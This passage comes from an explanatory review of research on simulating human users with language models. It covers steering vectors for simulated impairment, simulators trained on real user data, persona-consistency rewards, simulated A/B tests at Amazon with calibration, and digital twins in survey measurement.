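They had a language model write pairs of texts, such as an instruction to play someone with severe memory problems and one to play someone healthy, or a confused answer and a clear answer to the same question. They recorded the model's internal state for each text and averaged the differences within each pair. The average, $v$, points from "healthy" towards "forgetful". Adding it to the internal state while the model writes makes the output more forgetful.

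Adding a larger multiple of $v$ should simulate a more severe problem, but in practice the text soon becomes incoherent. Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors fixed the strength at a value $\alpha$ that works and varied how often they applied it:

$$h_t' = h_t + z_t\,\alpha\,v, \qquad P(z_t = 1) = s.$$

Here $h_t$ is the internal state at word $t$, and $z_t$ is a weighted coin toss. The change affects about one word in five at a severity $s$ of 0.2 and four in five at 0.8.

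In conversations with human therapists, evaluators could name up to two impaired abilities, and their choices included the intended one 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the best rival method. They also ordered mild, moderate and severe cases well, with an accuracy of 0.93 for reasoning problems, compared with 0.50 when a prompt only described the severity. The simulated problems overlapped somewhat, and memory loss looked like poor reasoning in 22% of cases.

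A language model generated all the texts used to derive $v$, so the method amplifies the model's portrayal of memory loss. No patients took part, the severity setting does not correspond to any clinical score, and the human therapists and evaluators were volunteers from the researchers' group and their colleagues. Slow processing is particularly hard to show in writing because a steered model can only write hesitations, whereas a real patient takes longer to answer.

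Steering could also represent fatigue if a designer raised $s$ with every page Dana reads and lowered it after a rest, following a curve measured in people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer* similarly lowers the accuracy of its simulated experts as they work. Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors kept the severity constant within each conversation, and their conversations ended after ten turns, so this remains untested.

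### Who decides how the state changes?

A built-in state guarantees that something carries forward from one step to the next, but whether it does so at a human rate depends on where the rules come from. Companies with large records could take the rules from their data. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, simulate people who receive marketing calls about financial products such as loans. They sorted customers' remarks from 72,296 real calls into nine topic groups and counted how often customers moved from one group to another. Their system, ProfileSim, uses these frequencies to choose what the simulated customer raises next.

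Even here, the designers set one of the most important numbers themselves. They fixed the chance that a customer stays within the same group of topics at 10%, although they could have measured it from the same calls. The next group also depends only on the current one, so a good or bad answer from the salesperson does not affect it.

| System | What it keeps track of | What determines the changes |
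|---|---|---|
| Sentipolis | Three numbers for mood | A language model's estimates and a half-life chosen by the designers |
| SimAI | A network of thoughts, feelings and behaviours | Networks that GPT-5 wrote from case reports |
| Steering | The severity of an impairment | A setting chosen by the user, applied to a difference between texts that a language model wrote |
| ProfileSim | The topic of the call | Frequencies in real calls, except for the 10% chance of staying |

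The evidence Sentipolis lacks could come from people who report their mood several times a day, or from recorded conversations like the therapy sessions in which real clients recovered from emotional shifts more slowly than simulated clients did. Researchers could estimate a half-life for each emotion from such records and test the estimates on people whose data they had not used.

### Training on what users wrote and thought

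A model can also learn these patterns from human records, without hand-written rules. But text seldom records both a person's state and the behaviour that followed. *MIMESIS*, from researchers at Meta and two universities, reduces this problem by using ThoughtTrace, a collection in which people who had talked to an AI assistant also reported why they sent their messages and how they reacted to the replies.

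The researchers first trained two small models on ordinary conversations to predict the user's next message. They then used ThoughtTrace to train the models to write a private thought before each message. Finally, they identified 13 recurring behaviours in the same collection and trained the models to show them while playing customers who need support. A customer might judge answers by a standard she never mentions, raise her demands a little after each answer, or refuse to clarify what she wants. The training reward was higher if the behaviour was recognisable, came at a suitable moment, sounded natural and fitted the facts of the case.

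RealUserSim compares simulated conversations with human ones on a scale up to 100. The larger MIMESIS model scored 94.0, against 80.6 for the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5. Its lead came mostly from how information emerged during the conversation (91.3 against 69.5) and from pacing (91.2 against 72.5). Earlier models trained to imitate users did badly on the User-Sim Index, but *MIMESIS* reports a higher score on it than the general-purpose models achieved.

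The 13 behaviours come from real users, but the reward does not measure how often real users show them. A simulator could learn to shift its demands convincingly and still do it far too often. The simulator's private thoughts are also predictions, modelled on people's own explanations of their behaviour, and those explanations may be wrong.

*MIMESIS* also reports that a GPT-5.5 assistant completed 63.6% of the tau-bench tasks with real customers and between 82.4% and 84.4% with customers simulated by three leading models. The 63.6% figure also appears in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, where the assistant ran on the older GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused that result, some of the gap comes from a better assistant rather than easier customers.

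Assistants trained by talking to MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across nine other user simulators, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained by talking to GPT-5.5. The test included no real people, so it doesn't show whether they would prefer the MIMESIS-trained assistants.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, studied that question with 283 people. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a chatbot model told to play a user. Another was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat. Participants talked to the resulting assistants and chose the one they preferred. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with the WildChat model won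 58%.

Better role-playing narrowed the gap but did not close it. In an automatic test on real users' tasks, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 55% of the time. This rose to 61% when the simulated user opened with a real person's first message and was given a persona, such as an impatient user. With the WildChat model it was 68%. Using a larger model as the simulated user clearly helped only the version trained on real messages, which reached 75%.

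The benefit was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, with no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on the assistant's ability than on the conversation. Suh and colleagues also gave each simulated user a finished goal taken from the real conversation, as Mehri and colleagues did. Their results show that real messages make better training material than role-play, but not that the simulated users became impatient or unsure when real ones would.

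### Does training for consistency remove realistic change?

Some training pushes in the opposite direction, making personas more consistent. Simulated patients with depression tend to become cheerful after a few kind words, which makes them unsuitable for training therapists. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to stay closer to its description when playing a patient, student or chat partner (*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*).

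They defined three measures of consistency. The first compares each line with the persona's description, the second compares it with earlier lines, and the third asks questions about the persona and checks whether the answers implied by the conversation still match the description. Their training used the comparison with the description:

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t),$$

where $P$ is the description, $r_t$ is the simulated person's line at turn $t$, and $J$ is 1 if a language model judges the two consistent and 0 otherwise. After training, $C$ was 37.6% higher for patients, 20.6% higher for students and 58.5% higher for chat partners than for the original model.

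The formula does not account for why a persona changes. Suppose a patient described as hopeless speaks 20 lines and, in the last five, after a useful conversation, admits that things might improve. If the judge marks those five lines as inconsistent, $C$ is 0.75. A patient who ignores the therapist completely scores 1. A patient who cheers up at line 16 for no reason also scores 0.75, so the training cannot distinguish a response to help from the unexplained inconsistency it was meant to correct. The same problem would arise if Dana were described as a careful shopper and gave up reading reviews after an hour.

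Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective. They did not test whether their trained simulated patients could still improve for a good reason. ProfileSim's training has a similar effect, because it rewards simulated customers for matching their assigned profile over the whole call. People also find consistency hard to judge. Human raters' agreement on the mental-health conversations was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

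A better reward would keep Dana's lasting traits steady but let her patience fall. The judge could also check whether an event in the conversation explains a change. Researchers could compare how quickly patients change in simulated and recorded sessions.

### Amazon's simulated trials

A company that only needs to know which of two banners gets more clicks might tolerate unrealistic simulated customers if it could correct the final number. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tested this at Amazon on 67 marketing comparisons from past A/B tests. For each comparison, they chose 1,000 customers who had taken part and gave a general-purpose model a profile of each customer's behaviour. The model then simulated whether that customer would click on the old banner and on the new one.

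Their analysis splits the error of such a simulation into two parts. Let $\tau$ be the banner's true effect, $\tau_{\text{sim}}$ the effect the simulation would show if it included every customer in the experiment, and $\hat{\tau}_{\text{sim}}$ the effect it shows with the agents actually used. Then

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{sim}} - \tau = \underbrace{(\tau_{\text{sim}} - \tau)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{(\hat{\tau}_{\text{sim}} - \tau_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{subsampling error}}.$$

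Suppose a banner raises the share of customers who click by 0.2 percentage points, a simulation of all customers would show a rise of 1.0 points, and a simulation with 1,000 agents shows 1.3 points. The approximation error is 0.8 points and the subsampling error is 0.3 points. Running more agents reduces only the subsampling error.

Hut and Masoero measured agreement on direction with "sign overlap". If the probability that the new banner is better is 90% in the real data and 60% in the simulation, the overlap is $1 - |0.9 - 0.6| = 0.7$. The average over all 67 comparisons was 0.70, where random guessing would give 0.50. The simulation was much worse at the practical decision of sorting banners into those to launch, those that do harm and those with no clear result. It agreed with the real experiments 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

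The main reason was that the simulated effects were far too large, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. Simulated customers responded more strongly to the difference between two banners than real ones did, probably in part because a real customer may scroll past a banner without noticing it, while a simulated one is given its wording and asked whether to click.

### Correcting the size of an effect

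To correct the exaggeration, Hut and Masoero used each customer's behaviour before the experiment. They hid part of that record, had the model predict it, and compared the predictions with what the customer had done. From the differences they fitted a curve that turns the model's predictions into realistic ones, using a standard method called Platt scaling:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = a \ln\frac{p}{1 - p} + b,$$

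where $p$ is the predicted chance of a click and $p'$ the corrected one. The past records determine $a$ and $b$.

In an invented example, the model gives Dana a 20% chance of clicking on the old banner and a 26% chance of clicking on the new one. In past records, people with predictions like these clicked far less often than predicted, and the fitted values are $a = 0.29$ and $b = -3.49$. The corrected chances are 2.0% and 2.2%, so the predicted effect shrinks from six percentage points to 0.2.

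On 16 of the experiments, this correction reduced the squared error about 77-fold after allowing for noise in the real results, so the typical error fell about ninefold. The correction used no data from the experiments, which makes the result more useful because a company has past records of its customers before it runs a test.

Most of the real effects were small, however, so a program that predicted no effect for every banner would also have had a small squared error. Hut and Masoero do not compare their results with such a program, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from knowledge about the banners. A simulation that prefers the wrong banner will also usually still prefer it after the correction, because if a customer's predicted chance of clicking rises with the new banner, the corrected chance rises too.

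### Why a correction cannot recover a mood

The simulated trials assume persona completeness. Hut and Masoero think this assumption is probably false because a profile leaves out current intent, mood and outside circumstances.

Suppose two nurses have the same profile, but one is browsing at leisure and the other has just come off a night shift. The model receives the same text for both, so it gives both the same prediction. The correction depends only on that prediction, so it can make the average of the two right, but it can't give them different results, whatever its curve.

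The average itself can be right even though the mood is missing, as long as the prediction reflects the usual mixture of moods among people with that profile. The trouble starts when the mixture changes. In another invented example, a colourful banner attracts people who are browsing and puts off people in a hurry:

| | Clicks, old banner | Clicks, new banner |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 6% | 8% |
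| In a hurry | 2% | 1% |
| Half browsing, half in a hurry | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 10% browsing, 90% in a hurry | 2.4% | 1.7% |

If past records come from ordinary weeks in which half the customers are browsing, a well-corrected simulation would predict more clicks for the new banner. In the last week before Christmas, when most people are in a hurry, the new banner would lose clicks. The customers' profiles would be the same in both periods, so the simulation would not show the change.

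Hut and Masoero also note that their experiments all concern clicks on marketing banners, and that they knew which customers had seen each banner, whereas a company planning a new test would have to predict this. They warn that screening ideas by simulation could discard changes that help people the model represents badly, such as infrequent shoppers.

### How many people can a twin replace?

Another correction, prediction-powered inference, combines simulated answers with a smaller number of real ones. For example, a researcher asks 200 people a question, has their digital twins answer it too, and adds twins of several thousand other people. If the twins' answers average 5.2, and the 200 people's own twins answered 0.4 too high on average, the corrected estimate is 4.8. This corrects the twins' average error, but the estimate is more precise than one from the 200 human answers alone only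 if the twins predict which people will answer above or below the average.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* calculates how much precision twins can add. In a comparison of two conditions, let $\rho$ be the correlation between people's and twins' answers after subtracting the average for each condition. An unlimited supply of twins can remove a share of the variance equal to about $\rho^2$. Making up for recruiting 10% too few people therefore requires $\rho^2$ above 0.1, or $\rho$ above 0.316.

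The researchers measured $\rho$ for the 12 comparisons from Toubia's data. The median was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. The last column of the table turns these correlations into the number of people, out of a planned 1,000, whom twins could replace at best:

| Effect tested | Effect in people (SDs) | Effect in twins (SDs) | $\rho$ | People replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0 |
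| Judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 29 |
| Caring about the proportion of lives saved more than the number | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 67 |

The twins reproduced the gain-or-loss effect fairly well but gave almost no information about which individuals would depart from the average. They gave the most information about individuals for the proportion of lives saved, but showed that effect in the wrong direction.

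The researchers then simulated studies that had reached only 90% of their planned size. In 500 attempts for each of the 12 comparisons, adding the twins never made up for the missing 10%. The twins came from GPT-4.1-mini, so the researchers also had six models, including GPT-5.4, predict how negatively American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. This question should suit the models better because a person's party is an obvious clue to the answer. The highest average correlation was 0.222, from GPT-5.4, and the best possible reduction in variance was 6.9%.

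Human answers did correct the averages in that test. For twins described by nine facts such as party, age and income, GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were off by 47 points on average, more than the real gaps between the parties' estimates and the truth, which were 24 to 38 points. Correcting the estimates with 25 human answers reduced the average error to 15 points, and using 500 reduced it to 3.5. Much of this improvement comes from the human answers, since 500 people give a good estimate without any twins. When the researchers had to work out from such a sample how much weight to give the twins, adding them often made the estimate less precise.

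Some of the variation the twins miss is noise that nobody could predict, but people with the same profile also answer differently partly because of their moods, doubts and passing intentions. A company could record some of these, for example by asking a sample of visitors on arrival how rushed they feel and adding each reply to that visitor's persona. The replies would be worth collecting if they raised $\rho$, but the company would need a fresh one from every person it wanted to simulate, because how rushed someone felt yesterday is a poor predictor of how rushed they feel today.
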